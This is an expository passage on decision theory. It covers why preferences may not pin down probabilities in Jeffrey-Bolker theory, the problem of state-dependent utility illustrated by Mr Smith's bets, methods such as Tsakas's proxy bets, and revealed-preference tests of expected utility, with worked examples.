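Richard Jeffrey wanted a theory that didn't require agents to have preferences about impossible acts. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble in which the weather will be fine tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin toss can't control the weather, but theories like Savage's need the agent to have preferences about such gambles. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent compares propositions, such as "it will be fine tomorrow" or "I will take an umbrella", and keeps its actual beliefs about what causes what.

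Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a value V(A), which is how good it would be for A to be true. If A can be true in several ways, V(A) is the average of their values, weighted by how probable each is given A. For example, the value of a swim with friends depends on how likely the agent is to get cramp.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. Its averaging axiom concerns two propositions that cannot both be true. If the agent prefers one of them, "one or the other" must rank strictly between them, and if the agent is indifferent, all three must rank equally. Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that this axiom alone is too weak to produce a probability and a value for each proposition.

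The other distinctive axiom, impartiality, is based on a test of equal probability. Suppose that no two of A, B and C can be true together, and that the agent is indifferent between A and B but prefers C to both. If the agent is also indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then A and B must be equally probable. If A were more probable than B, C would be less probable given "A or C" than given "B or C", so "A or C" would be worse. The axiom requires the test to give the same result for every C that the agent ranks above or below A and B. Jeffrey admitted that he included the axiom because the theorem needed it.

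The theorem also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, consistent and continuous, and that every proposition can be divided into narrower ones without end. But even then, the preferences usually leave a whole family of admissible pairs. If P and V fit the preferences, so do

P′ = P(cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, which makes V′ rise whenever V rises and so preserves the ranking. Second, cV(T) + d must equal 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Third, cV(A) + d must be positive for every proposition A that the agent considers possible, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. Bolker proved that every pair that fits the preferences has this form.

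For example, suppose the agent thinks fine weather and rain are equally likely, and gives them values of 1 and −1. Let c = 0.5, d = 1, a = 1 and b = 0. The value of T is 0, so all three conditions hold. The new probability of fine weather is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and its new value is 1/1.5 = 2/3. The new probability of rain is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and its new value is −1/0.5 = −2. A fair coin that the agent doesn't care about gives some further propositions to compare:

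| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Fine, or rain and heads | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.875 | 2/7 |
| Fine or rain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rain, or fine and heads | 0.75 | −1/3 | 0.625 | −2/5 |
| Rain | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The ranking is the same under both pairs, although one agent thinks rain and fine weather are equally likely and the other thinks fine weather is three times as likely as rain. In this example, c can be any number between −1 and 1, and the new probability of fine weather is (1 + c)/2, so the agent's preferences rule out only 0 and 1. The preferences do identify some other probabilities. For example, every admissible pair makes heads and tails equally likely on a fine day, because the agent is indifferent between "fine and heads" and "fine and tails".

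Broome's impossible gamble would distinguish the two pairs. Suppose a coin toss could make the weather fine or wet with equal chances. Under the original pair, this would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as leaving the weather alone. Under the new pair, it would be worth 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × (−2) = −2/3, so the agent would rather leave the weather alone. Savage's theory and Anscombe and Aumann's theory can identify the probabilities because they include such comparisons.

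### When only one probability function remains

The family shrinks to one probability function if V has neither an upper nor a lower limit. If c were positive, some proposition would be bad enough to make cV + d negative, and if c were negative, some proposition would be good enough to do so. So c must be 0 and d must be 1. The probabilities then can't change, and the values can only change in unit and zero point, as in Savage's theory. But Broome points out that it is unclear what distinguishes the preferences of an agent whose values are unbounded in both directions. Jeffrey gave an exact condition, but Broome finds it hard to interpret.

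The philosopher James Joyce proposed using both preferences and judgements about which propositions are more likely. If these judgements are consistent with each other and suitably connected to the preferences, they determine a unique probability function. Joyce does not consider it a defect that preferences alone don't determine one, since he thinks they could do so only under excessively strong conditions, like Savage's. It is a serious problem for economists who accept only evidence from choices, and *Decision Theory* suggests that this may be one of the main reasons they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. Richard Bradley instead extended the preferences to conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, the match will be cancelled", and also obtained a unique probability function.

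Any two different probability functions among the admissible pairs put at least some propositions in a different order of likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when there are infinitely many propositions, as Bolker's theorem requires, two probability functions that put them all in the same order must be identical.

### Why real records fall short

Every real record is finite, and this alone prevents it from identifying exact probabilities and utilities as these theorems do. Suppose a probability–utility pair fits a finite list of strict preferences. Each preferred act then has a higher expected utility by some margin, so very small changes to the probabilities and utilities will not reverse any preference, and infinitely many other pairs also fit the list.

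Exact indifference could remove this slack, and Ramsey's method depends on it at every step. But a choice does not show whether the agent was indifferent. The analyst can observe that the doctor prefers the bet on pneumonia when 24% of the wheel is marked and the wheel when 26% is marked, which puts the doctor's probability of pneumonia between 24% and 26%.

The complete list would also be enormous. With ten states and four outcomes, there are just over a million acts in Savage's sense and about 550 billion pairs of acts. Even if the agent went through them all, their beliefs would probably change along the way. The theorems concern preferences held at a single time, but a doctor who has treated a hundred patients may have learned something about pneumonia from the first fifty.

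In practice, the theorems are most useful for deciding which choices to offer the agent, such as a few choices between a bet on pneumonia and a bet on the spin of a wheel.

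## Why can different beliefs and values produce the same choices, and what separates them?

The doctor was indifferent between a bet on pneumonia and a bet on a roulette wheel that wins on 25% of its rim, which suggested that the doctor's probability of pneumonia was 25%. But the bet on pneumonia pays only if the patient has it, while the wheel can pay either way. If the doctor enjoys money less when a patient is ill, the bet on pneumonia is less attractive than the doctor's belief alone would make it, and the doctor's probability is above 25%.

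Economists call utility state-dependent when the same outcome has different utilities in different states. Insurance economists, for example, routinely assume that people value money differently in sickness and in health. Baccelli (2015) points out in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that state-dependence causes no particular difficulty in insurance economics but becomes a problem when inferring beliefs from bets.

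### The rescaling argument

Start with any probability–utility pair that rationalises an agent's choices, and pick a positive weight λ(s) for each state. Multiply the probability of each state by its weight, then divide by the total, C = Σ λ(s)p(s), so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Divide every utility in a state by that state's weight:

p′(s) = λ(s)p(s)/C and u′(a,s) = u(a,s)/λ(s)

Multiplying the new probability by the new utility cancels the weights and leaves p(s)u(a,s)/C. Every act's expected utility is therefore the old one divided by C, so the ranking of acts stays the same. Since the weights can be any positive numbers, the analyst can reach any probabilities that leave exactly the same states possible.

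In the umbrella example, the probability of rain was 0.6, and the expected utility was 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it. Weighting rain by 1/3 and dry weather by 1 lowers the probability of rain to 1/3 and triples the utilities on a rainy day, so taking the umbrella is now worth 15 in the rain and still 5 otherwise. The expected utilities become 8.33 for taking it and 6.67 for leaving it, still a ratio of 5 to 4. An agent with the new numbers thinks rain is less likely than the original agent does, but cares three times as much about staying dry when it rains. The two agents make the same choice here and in every other decision that depends only on the weather.

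Savage's theorem yields a unique probability because it allows only utility functions that are the same in every state. If the old and new utilities must both have this property, the weights must all be equal, and equal weights do not change the probabilities.

### What the doctor's bets show now

The doctor bet on pneumonia at $4 against $1 but refused $2 against $1. Suppose a dollar is worth m times as much to the doctor when the patient is ill. Accepting the first bet then shows that 4 × m × p is at least 1 − p, and the two decisions together give

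0.25 ≤ m × o ≤ 0.5

If m is 1, the probability of pneumonia is between 20% and 33%, as before. If m is 1/2, it is between 33% and 50%, and if m is 2, it is between 11% and 20%. The wheel doesn't separate m from o either, because a doctor who is indifferent when a quarter of the rim is marked reveals only that m × o is 1/3.

The treatment decisions put o × k between 1/3 and 1, so dividing by m × o shows that k/m is between 2/3 and 4. This ratio compares the two harms in dollars. If the doctor would pay $600 to undo a missed case and $300 to undo a needless treatment, k/m is 2. But the doctor would pay the $600 in one state and the $300 in the other, and a dollar may not matter equally in both. So the earlier refusal of $3 against $1 shows that the doctor would pay at least as much to undo a missed case as to undo a needless treatment, but not, as it seemed, that the doctor considers a missed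 case at least as bad.

### Mr Smith's bets

The best-known example comes from an exchange of letters between Aumann and Savage. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she wants to know how likely he thinks it is to succeed. To find out, a decision theorist lets him bet on success or failure for prizes of up to $100. Baccelli assumes that x dollars have a utility of x for Mr Smith if his wife survives, and considers four ways he might value the money if she dies.

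| Mr Smith after his wife's death | Utility of x dollars then | His real probability of success | Which of Savage's postulates fails | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | The fourth: the size of the prize must not affect which event he bets on | No consistent beliefs |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | The third: he must rank outcomes the same way in every possible state | Failure is less likely than an impossible event |
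| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | None | Success is certain |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | None | Success has a probability of 2/3 |

The cautious husband can bet on failure, which he gives a probability of 0.5, or on success combined with a one-in-five draw, which he gives a probability of 0.1. For a prize of $100, the combination has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and failure has 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he bets on the combination. For a prize of $9, the combination has 0.9 and failure has 1.5, so he bets on failure. His bets therefore rank the two events differently depending on the prize, even though his beliefs are consistent.

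The ascetic husband would rather not have money if his wife dies. So he prefers a bet on something impossible, which never pays, to a bet on failure, which might pay. He has this preference whatever the size of the prize, so he satisfies the fourth postulate but violates the third. Baccelli had not seen this combination pointed out before.

In both of these cases, the analyst can at least tell from the bets that something is wrong. The other two husbands satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so their bets don't reveal a problem. The devastated husband doesn't care what he wins if his wife dies, so he never gives anything up for a bet on failure, and an analyst using Savage's method would conclude that he thinks failure is impossible. The same could happen with a political expert who expects a candidate to win but thinks the victory would be so disastrous that no winnings would matter. The downhearted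 husband values every dollar half as much if his wife dies, so he bets exactly like someone who values money equally in both cases and thinks the operation has a 2/3 probability of success. His wife would be too optimistic if she relied on that figure.

This error arises because the death of Mr Smith's wife changes how much he values the prize. If her death instead lowered his utility by 1,000 however much he won, his bets would reveal his beliefs correctly, because no bet could change the loss.

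Paying for accurate forecasts does not help either. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) shows this for the quadratic scoring rule, which pays a fixed amount minus a penalty based on the squared error of the forecast. A forecaster who maximises expected utility will shift the forecast towards the state where money is worth more. Under this rule, the downhearted husband would report 2/3, the same figure we would infer from his bets.

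Savage agreed that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". He suggested describing the outcomes more fully, as "$50 and my wife has died" or "$50 and my wife has recovered". As with lemonade in hot weather, the theory then requires preferences about impossible acts, such as one that guarantees $50 and a recovered wife even if the operation fails.

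Some decision theorists prefer not to separate probability from utility. For each outcome in each state, they infer only the product of the two, which is enough to predict further choices among the same kinds of acts. But the product doesn't show whether beliefs or values explain a choice, which can matter to someone trying to change it. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, gives the example of a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. If people find the belts uncomfortable, the government should have them redesigned, but if people think only reckless drivers crash, it should inform them about the risks.

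### Which outcomes stay constant?

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) argued that the probability an analyst infers depends on which outcomes the analyst treats as having the same value in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, illustrates this with two currencies. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if a bill passes and half a euro if it fails, and an agent is indifferent between getting $100 if the bill passes and getting $100 if it fails. If a dollar has the same utility either way, the agent must assign a probability of 1/2 to the bill passing.

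But $100 will be worth €100 if the bill passes and only €50 if it fails. An analyst who assumes that each euro adds the same utility, whether or not the bill passes, gets p × 100 = (1 − p) × 50, so p is 1/3. Both analysts can explain all of the agent's bets. Learning that the agent lives in Ohio and never shops abroad might help to choose between their explanations, but the bets don't reveal that information.

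Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, concludes that state-independent utility is a tacit convention that Savage's axioms do not imply. The axioms ensure that some state-independent utility function fits the agent's preferences, as one does for the downhearted husband, but not that this is the agent's actual utility function. So even when the theorem gives a unique probability, that probability may not match the agent's beliefs. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects that requiring state-independence also greatly limits where the theory applies.

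### Bets that hedge an existing risk

An agent can seem to have state-dependent utility because the analyst doesn't know what else the agent stands to gain or lose. Suppose an ice-cream seller will have $900 if tomorrow is sunny and $400 if it rains, and that the utility of any total is its square root. An extra dollar adds about 1/60 to the seller's utility on a sunny day and 1/40 on a rainy one, so it is worth 1.5 times as much in the rain. Because the seller uses bets as insurance, an analyst who takes small bets at face value will infer a 60% probability of rain even if the seller thinks rain and sun are equally likely.

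Tsakas warns that the same thing can happen with expert forecasts. Small investors copy the predictions of large ones without knowing what the large ones already own, and a professional gambler may have offsetting bets elsewhere. The analyst needs to know about these existing stakes unless the agent values every extra dollar equally. In 1999, Jaffray and Karni proposed a procedure that first measures the hidden stakes and then the beliefs. According to Tsakas, this procedure takes a lot of data and does not cover people like Mr Smith, who care about the event itself.

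### Letting the agent influence the event

The economist Jacques Drèze suggested in 1961 that choices can reveal more when the agent has some control over the event. One of his examples is an archer who bets on his own shot. If offered $100 for missing, the archer may miss on purpose, so the bet is a poor measure of his confidence. But his aim shows which result he prefers, given the prizes. A bet on the weather cannot show this, because the bettor cannot affect the weather.

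Baccelli explains why influence can block the rescaling argument. Suppose the archer hits the target with a probability of 0.8 if he aims at it and 0.2 if he aims away, and the analyst tries to double the weight of a hit. The weighted probabilities add up to 2 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.8 when he aims at the target and 2 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.2 when he aims away. The original argument preserved the ranking because the analyst divided every expected utility by the same total. Here the totals differ, as they would with any unequal weights, so a bet that makes him aim at the target loses value relative to one that makes him aim away, and some of his preferences between such bets would reverse.

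With more than two states, the agent needs more control. For three states, the agent must be able to bring about three probability distributions, none of which is a weighted combination of the other two. Baccelli's proof also assumes that influencing the event has no disutility for the agent, or always the same amount, and that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on which bet led to it. An archer who finds careful aiming tiring would violate the first assumption.

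The method cannot help Mrs Smith, because her husband has no influence over the operation. It cannot help with the doctor either, because nothing the doctor does now can change whether the patient already has pneumonia.

### Asking about hypothetical lotteries

*An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) adds a second set of preferences, over imaginary lotteries that specify both the state and the prize. In one such lottery, there is a 50% chance that the operation has succeeded and Mr Smith has $50, and a 50% chance that it has failed and he has nothing. Because the lottery fixes these chances, his own opinion about whether the operation succeeded should not affect how he values the lottery.

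The downhearted husband would find this lottery exactly as good as an even chance of either success with no money or failure with $100, so a dollar is worth twice as much to him after a success as after a failure. His real bets show that the odds of success times this relative value equal 2. The odds must be 1, so his probability of success is 1/2, which is what he actually believes.

The method also works for the cautious and ascetic husbands. It cannot find the devastated husband's probability of failure, but it can show why he ignores bets on failure. If he doesn't care about money even in imaginary lotteries where the operation has failed, that indifference explains his real bets, and he may well think failure likely. If he does care about money in those lotteries, he must think failure impossible.

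The analyst has to assume that the imaginary and real preferences agree. Karni and Schmeidler's consistency axiom requires the agent to rank prizes within a state the same way in the imaginary and real settings, provided the agent considers the state possible. If Mr Smith says he would give money away after his wife's death but eagerly takes bets that pay him if she dies, the analyst cannot combine his stated preferences with his bets.

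A more basic difficulty is that some of the comparisons do not correspond to any choice. Karni and Schmeidler give the example of a football fan who can watch a match in an open stadium or at home. We can easily ask what the fan would do if the forecast gave a 15% chance of rain. But the theory also requires the fan to compare sitting in the stadium in the rain with sitting at home while the sun shines, and they admit that it is hard to imagine really facing that choice. They still think such comparisons make sense, because someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land has chosen between different chances of survival. Karni (2003) later calls these preferences "introspective" in *On the Representation of Beliefs by Probabilities*.

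A 1983 version by Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind requires less of the agent, who only has to say what they would choose if they held one particular set of probabilities. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the choice of these probabilities is arbitrary, and that this version doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Karni and Schmeidler's original system does guarantee one, but it requires the comparisons that nobody could ever face.

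### Watching choices as information arrives

The doctor's decisions before and after a single test only narrowed down the product o × k. A long series of decisions can reveal more if the analyst counts how often the doctor treats. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it, and the doctor treats exactly the patients who test positive. If the doctor ends up treating 35% of a large group of similar patients, then

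0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.35

and p is 0.25. The cost ratio affects whether a positive result is enough to make the doctor treat, but not how often positive results occur.

This is a simplified version of an approach that Jay Lu published in 2019. As Tsakas describes it, Lu uses the frequency of choices to estimate how often each signal occurs. The analyst either knows how reliable the signal is or works it out by comparing choices under two signals. The approach suits hiring, lending and medical advice, where the same kind of decision comes up many times, but it cannot measure beliefs about a single election or Mrs Smith's operation.

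The calculation also assumes that the doctor's expectations match the real frequencies. If a quarter of the patients have pneumonia but the doctor thinks half of them do, the doctor may still treat exactly those who test positive. The analyst would then conclude that the doctor's probability is 25%, when it is 50%.

Karni has combined information with influence in a series of papers since 2011. The agent receives a signal, then chooses both a bet and an action that affects the event. Like Drèze's approach, this requires an agent who can influence the event.

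### Betting on a proxy

Tsakas uses ordinary bets but places them on a different event, which he calls a proxy. The agent must have no stake in the proxy once the original state is known. His main example is a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness, and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money were worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her probability of recovery would be 90%. But she may value money much more if he recovers.

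Suppose the husband takes part in a drug trial, and his wife knows that he had a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise got a placebo. The analyst offers her a bet on whether he got the drug that counts only if he recovers. She then wins or loses money only if he has recovered, so the special value of money in that case cancels out. A second bet counts only if he stays paralysed.

In Tsakas's example, these bets show that she thinks there is an 80% chance that he got the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. Write r for her overall probability of recovery. Since she knows that the chance of getting the drug was 50%,

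0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5

and r is 0.25. This gives the probability of every combination:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The analyst wants to know what probability she would have given to his recovery without the trial. Since a placebo should not affect recovery, this is her probability that he recovers if he got the placebo, 0.05/0.50 = 10%.

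The known 50% chance rules out the rescaling. If the analyst doubled the weight of recovery, the probability that he got the drug would rise to 0.70/1.25 = 56%, but the wife knows it is 50%.

Together with the insurance decision, a 10% chance of recovery implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if her husband recovers. Tsakas made up the figures to show the method, but an analyst who got this result from a real person would have good reason to check the answers. Small errors in the answers can change the estimate substantially. If the wife had said 45% instead of 40%, the estimated chance of recovery would have dropped from 10% to about 6%.

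The method has four conditions. First, once the wife knows whether her husband recovered, she must not care which treatment he got. This would fail if the drug had lasting side effects. Second, the placebo must leave her original belief unchanged, which it won't if she believes in the placebo effect. Third, she must accept that the chance of getting the drug was 50%. Fourth, she must think that the drug affects recovery, since otherwise her two answers would be the same and r could be anything. If the first condition holds, her bets can test the fourth, but they cannot confirm the other three.

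Tsakas compares this to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. If the drug trial is unsuitable, the analyst can look for another proxy, such as a harmless gene that half of all men carry and that is linked to recovery, or create one. To create one, the analyst has doctors, medical students or AI tools each predict whether the husband will recover, and puts a green ball in an urn for every "yes" and a red ball for every "no". The analyst then adds balls that represent no prediction, half of them green and half red, and draws one ball from the urn. The wife learns its colour and what share of the balls of that colour represent real predictions, and bets on whether this one does. Once she knew whether her husband had recovered, she would probably have no reason to care whether the ball represented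 a real prediction.

### Agents who do not maximise expected utility

Every agent so far has had a single probability for each state. Some models instead give the agent a range of probabilities, to represent people who feel unable to settle on one. In the most cautious version, the agent judges each act by the probability in the range that makes that act look worst.

Mononen uses health insurance to show how this helps. Suppose a buyer has no idea how likely an injury is and considers every probability from 0 to 1. The worst case is whichever state has the lower utility, so the buyer will want the same utility in both. If the buyer starts with $50,000 and chooses a policy that leaves $80,000 after an injury and $47,000 otherwise, the analyst learns that $80,000 when injured is as good to the buyer as $47,000 when healthy. The same purchase by someone who maximises expected utility would never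 reveal this, because either a high probability of injury or a high value of money when injured could explain it.

Mononen proves a much more general result for a family of models that includes several of the best-known alternatives to expected utility. In these models, choices identify both the agent's range of probabilities and its state-dependent utilities, provided the range is full-dimensional. With three states that matter to the agent, for example, the range must cover an area when plotted on a graph, not just a line. In a still wider family, choices identify the probabilities and the differences between utilities within each state, but not how utility levels compare across states. Mononen therefore calls the impossibility under expected utility a "knife-edge case".

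Baccelli had reached a similar conclusion by a different route in 2019. A cautious agent uses different probabilities for different acts, because the worst case depends on the act. Mathematically, this is just like the archer whose aim depends on the bet, so the rescaling fails for the same reason, even though the agent cannot influence the states. Baccelli rejects Drèze and Aldo Rustichini's claim that choices can separate probabilities from utilities only to the extent that the agent can influence the states.

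These results are of limited use for learning what someone believes. The insurance buyer's choices reveal a lot about the value of money, but the only belief they reveal is that an injury could have any probability. Baccelli also notes that a range inferred from choices may mix what the agent believes with how much the agent dislikes uncertainty. The results also do not help with agents who maximise expected utility, which many theorists consider the standard of rational choice.

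### Are choices ever enough?

Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution must use preferences that choices cannot reveal, at least when the agent cannot influence the event. The downhearted husband bets exactly like a more optimistic man who values money equally in both states, so no bets on the operation could tell them apart. Choices cannot test the usual convention either. In Karni and Schmeidler's terms, it assumes that Mr Smith is indifferent between having $50 with his wife alive and having $50 with his wife dead, and nobody can offer him that choice. Baccelli also describes an agent whose utility for x dollars is x, −x, √x and −√x in four different states, and knows of no method that could find this agent's probabilities from choices alone.

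Nau had gone further in 2001, arguing that a true probability makes sense only as something the theory takes for granted and the agent reports. Mononen's theorem is a good reply to the claim that choices can never separate beliefs from values, but by 2019 Baccelli was defending only the narrower claim that they cannot do so within expected utility. He accepted that they sometimes can outside it, if utility does not depend on the act.

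Tsakas's method is harder to classify. The wife makes only ordinary bets and never has to compare her husband's recovery with his paralysis. But the analyst must know that she doesn't care which treatment he got, and her bets could at most show that this is false. If "beyond choices" only means having the agent answer questions about impossible choices, the method is a counterexample to Baccelli's claim. If it also includes knowing what the agent cares about, the claim still holds for agents who maximise expected utility.

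## How is a finite record of choices tested?

A bet at fixed odds gives the agent only two options, so each answer rules out fairly little. Economists learn more from each decision by letting the agent divide a budget among assets that each pay in only one state. An agent who buys one portfolio turns down every other portfolio the budget would have covered. After several purchases at different prices, the analyst can test whether any probability–utility pair rationalises the whole record, that is, whether the admissible set is non-empty.

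A weaker test checks only whether the agent maximises some utility function over whole portfolios, which need not split into probabilities and utilities of outcomes. Suppose the agent buys portfolio A when portfolio B would have cost no more. Then A must be at least as good as B, and if B would have cost less, A must be better, assuming the agent always prefers more money. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out any cycle of such comparisons in which at least one is strict. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record satisfies this axiom exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function over portfolios rationalises it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains that this function can always be chosen to be concave, and that the analyst can check whether one exists by solving a finite set of linear inequalities.

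### A record that passes one test and fails the other

Suppose a unit of a rain asset pays $10 if it rains on a certain day, and a unit of a sun asset pays $10 if it doesn't. An agent makes two purchases:

| | Price of rain asset | Price of sun asset | Units bought (rain, sun) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | $2 | $1 | 2, 1 | $5 |
| Second purchase | $1 | $1 | 3, 4 | $7 |

At the second set of prices, the agent could have bought the first portfolio for $3 but chose the second, so it prefers the second. At the first set of prices, the second portfolio would have cost $10, more than the agent had to spend. The comparisons don't form a cycle, so the record passes Afriat's test.

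But no risk-averse agent who maximises expected utility could have made both purchases. Risk aversion here means that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. In the first purchase, the agent bought more of the rain asset although it cost twice as much as the sun asset, so rain would have to be at least twice as likely as sun, with a probability of at least 2/3. In the second, the agent bought more of the sun asset when the two cost the same, so the probability of rain would have to be at most 1/2, which contradicts the first requirement.

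### The Echenique–Saito axiom

Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found the exact condition for any number of states and purchases. If a risk-averse agent holds some of every asset, moving a dollar from one asset to another must not help. When the utility function is smooth, this means that for each state s in each purchase k,

p(s) × u′(xₖ(s)) = vₖ × qₖ(s)

Here xₖ(s) is what the portfolio pays in state s, and qₖ(s) is the price of that state's asset. The marginal utility u′ is the rate at which extra money adds utility, and vₖ is the rate at which a larger budget would have added expected utility in that purchase. The analyst observes the payoffs and prices but not p, u′ or vₖ.

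The axiom uses comparisons from which these unknowns drop out. It applies to every list of pairs of payoffs from the record that meets three conditions:

1. In every pair, the first payoff is larger than the second.
2. Each state appears as often among the first payoffs as among the second payoffs.
3. Each purchase appears as often among the first payoffs as among the second payoffs.

Write qᵢ for the price at which the agent bought the first payoff in pair i, and qᵢ′ for the price of the second. For every such list, the product of the price ratios must satisfy

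Π (qᵢ/qᵢ′) ≤ 1

This follows from dividing the equation for the first payoff in each pair by the equation for the second, then multiplying the results together. The probabilities cancel because each state appears as often among the first payoffs as among the second, and the vₖ cancel because the same is true of each purchase. The product of the price ratios therefore equals the product of the marginal utility ratios. Since the first payoff in each pair is larger, a risk-averse agent's marginal utility is no higher there, so none of the marginal utility ratios can exceed 1.

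In the example, one pair is the 2 units of rain and 1 unit of sun from the first purchase, and the other is the 4 units of sun and 3 units of rain from the second. Each state and each purchase appears once on each side, so the list qualifies. The product of the price ratios is (2/1) × (1/1) = 2, so the record fails the test.

Echenique and Saito call their condition the strong axiom of revealed subjective expected utility. They prove that it is also sufficient, meaning that any record that satisfies it is rationalised by some pair with a positive probability for every state and an increasing, concave utility function. There are infinitely many lists, because a list can repeat payoffs, but the analyst doesn't have to check each one. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, as it did for the doctor's odds and cost ratio, and linear programming can then determine whether the record satisfies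 the axiom.

A similar axiom for state-dependent utility replaces the second condition with the requirement that both payoffs in each pair come from the same state. The rain and sun record passes, because the second portfolio pays more than the first in both states, so no list of such pairs can include each purchase equally often on both sides. The record therefore fits an agent whose utility curve for money differs between rain and sun. Making every dollar worth twice as much in the rain would not be enough, because that has the same effect as raising the probability of rain, and no probability fits the record if the curve is the same in both states.

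### Allowing for agents who like risk

An agent who enjoys risk can fail the Echenique–Saito test even while maximising expected utility. The test in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2015) requires only that utility rises continuously with money. Its unknowns are the utilities of zero and of each payoff in the record, along with the probabilities if the analyst doesn't know them.

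The analyst lists every portfolio that can be made from these payoffs. Each purchase must have at least as high an expected utility as every listed portfolio the agent could have afforded, and a higher one than any that would have cost less. Checking the list is enough because any other affordable portfolio can be rounded down, state by state, to one on the list. If utility rises only in steps, at the payoffs in the record, rounding down doesn't change a portfolio's expected utility, so a purchase that passes the test against the listed portfolios also passes it against all the others. Polisson and colleagues prove that the steps can then be replaced with a continuous, increasing function.

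In the rain and sun example, the agent could have spent the first $5 on 1 unit of rain and 3 of sun. Write p for the probability of rain and u(n) for the utility of the payoff from n units. The first purchase then requires

p × u(2) + (1 − p) × u(1) ≥ p × u(1) + (1 − p) × u(3)

Since u(3) is larger than u(2), this can hold only if p is above 1/2. In the second purchase, 4 units of rain and 3 of sun would also have cost $7, so p can be at most 1/2. The record therefore fails the test even if the agent likes risk.

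As in the umbrella example, these inequalities are linear when the analyst knows p, and bilinear when p is unknown too, because it multiplies the unknown utilities. A finite procedure can decide whether a bilinear system has a solution, but it can take far too long. The problem is manageable with two states, because the analyst can try one value of p after another and solve a linear problem each time.

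Polisson and colleagues also give a record, with two equally likely states, that only a taste for risk can explain. The agent first buys 2 units of each asset when 3 of one and 1 of the other would have cost less. Later the agent buys 7 units of one and 1 of the other when 6 and 2 were affordable. Utilities of 0, 2, 3 and 6 for payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 7 units fit both purchases. No concave utility function fits them, because the purchases imply that going from 6 units to 7 adds more utility than going from 2 to 3. The published version of the method (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2020) can either allow such preferences or require risk aversion.

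Assuming risk aversion thus makes a difference to a test of expected utility, whereas assuming concavity in Afriat's theorem rules out no further data. In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) study the related property of convexity, which roughly means that a mixture of two portfolios is at least as good as the worse of the two. They give an efficient test for convexity and describe other settings where, as in Afriat's, it rules out no data that rationality allows.

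### Measuring how far a record is from passing

Long records almost never pass an exact test, because people make mistakes. Afriat proposed measuring how badly a record fails by shrinking the budgets. Suppose an agent spends $10 on portfolio A when B would have cost $9, and later spends $10 on B when A would have cost $8. The two purchases contradict each other. If the analyst counts only alternatives that cost less than 90% of what the agent spent, B no longer counts as an alternative to A and the contradiction disappears. The efficiency score is 0.9, which suggests that the agent wasted up to 10% of the budget. Polisson and colleagues apply the same idea to expected utility by finding the largest share of the budgets at which some pair of probabilities and utilities fits the choices.

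Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018) argue in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* that shrinking budgets is the wrong correction for expected utility. The theory restricts how an agent trades money in one state for money in another, and that trade depends on relative prices rather than on the size of the budget. For example, Afriat's original score for the rain and sun record is a perfect 1, although no probability–utility pair fits the record.

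They instead let the agent's beliefs, utilities or perceived prices vary from one purchase to the next, and look for the smallest variation that makes the record fit. Suppose everyone knows that rain and sun are equally likely. The first purchase, in which the agent bought more of the rain asset at twice the price, fits a risk-averse agent who on that occasion

- believed that rain was twice as likely as sun,
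- got twice as much utility from money in the rain, or
- misread the price of the rain asset as $1.

Each of these changes a ratio between the two states by a factor of 2. The largest such factor is defined as 1 + e, where e is the distance, so here e is 1. Echenique and colleagues prove that the three kinds of change always give the same distance, so the measure can't show whether the agent had odd beliefs, odd tastes or trouble reading prices. They also have a version for unknown probabilities.

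The efficiency score and the distance both depend on the worst part of the record, so one careless purchase can make the result poor even if fifty others are good. Unlike a model of random error, neither measure estimates how probable a mistake is.

### Experiments with two accounts

In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) applied these tests to real purchases. In a laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, 127 students each made 20 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts. The value of a token in each account changed between decisions, which has the same effect as changing the prices of two assets.

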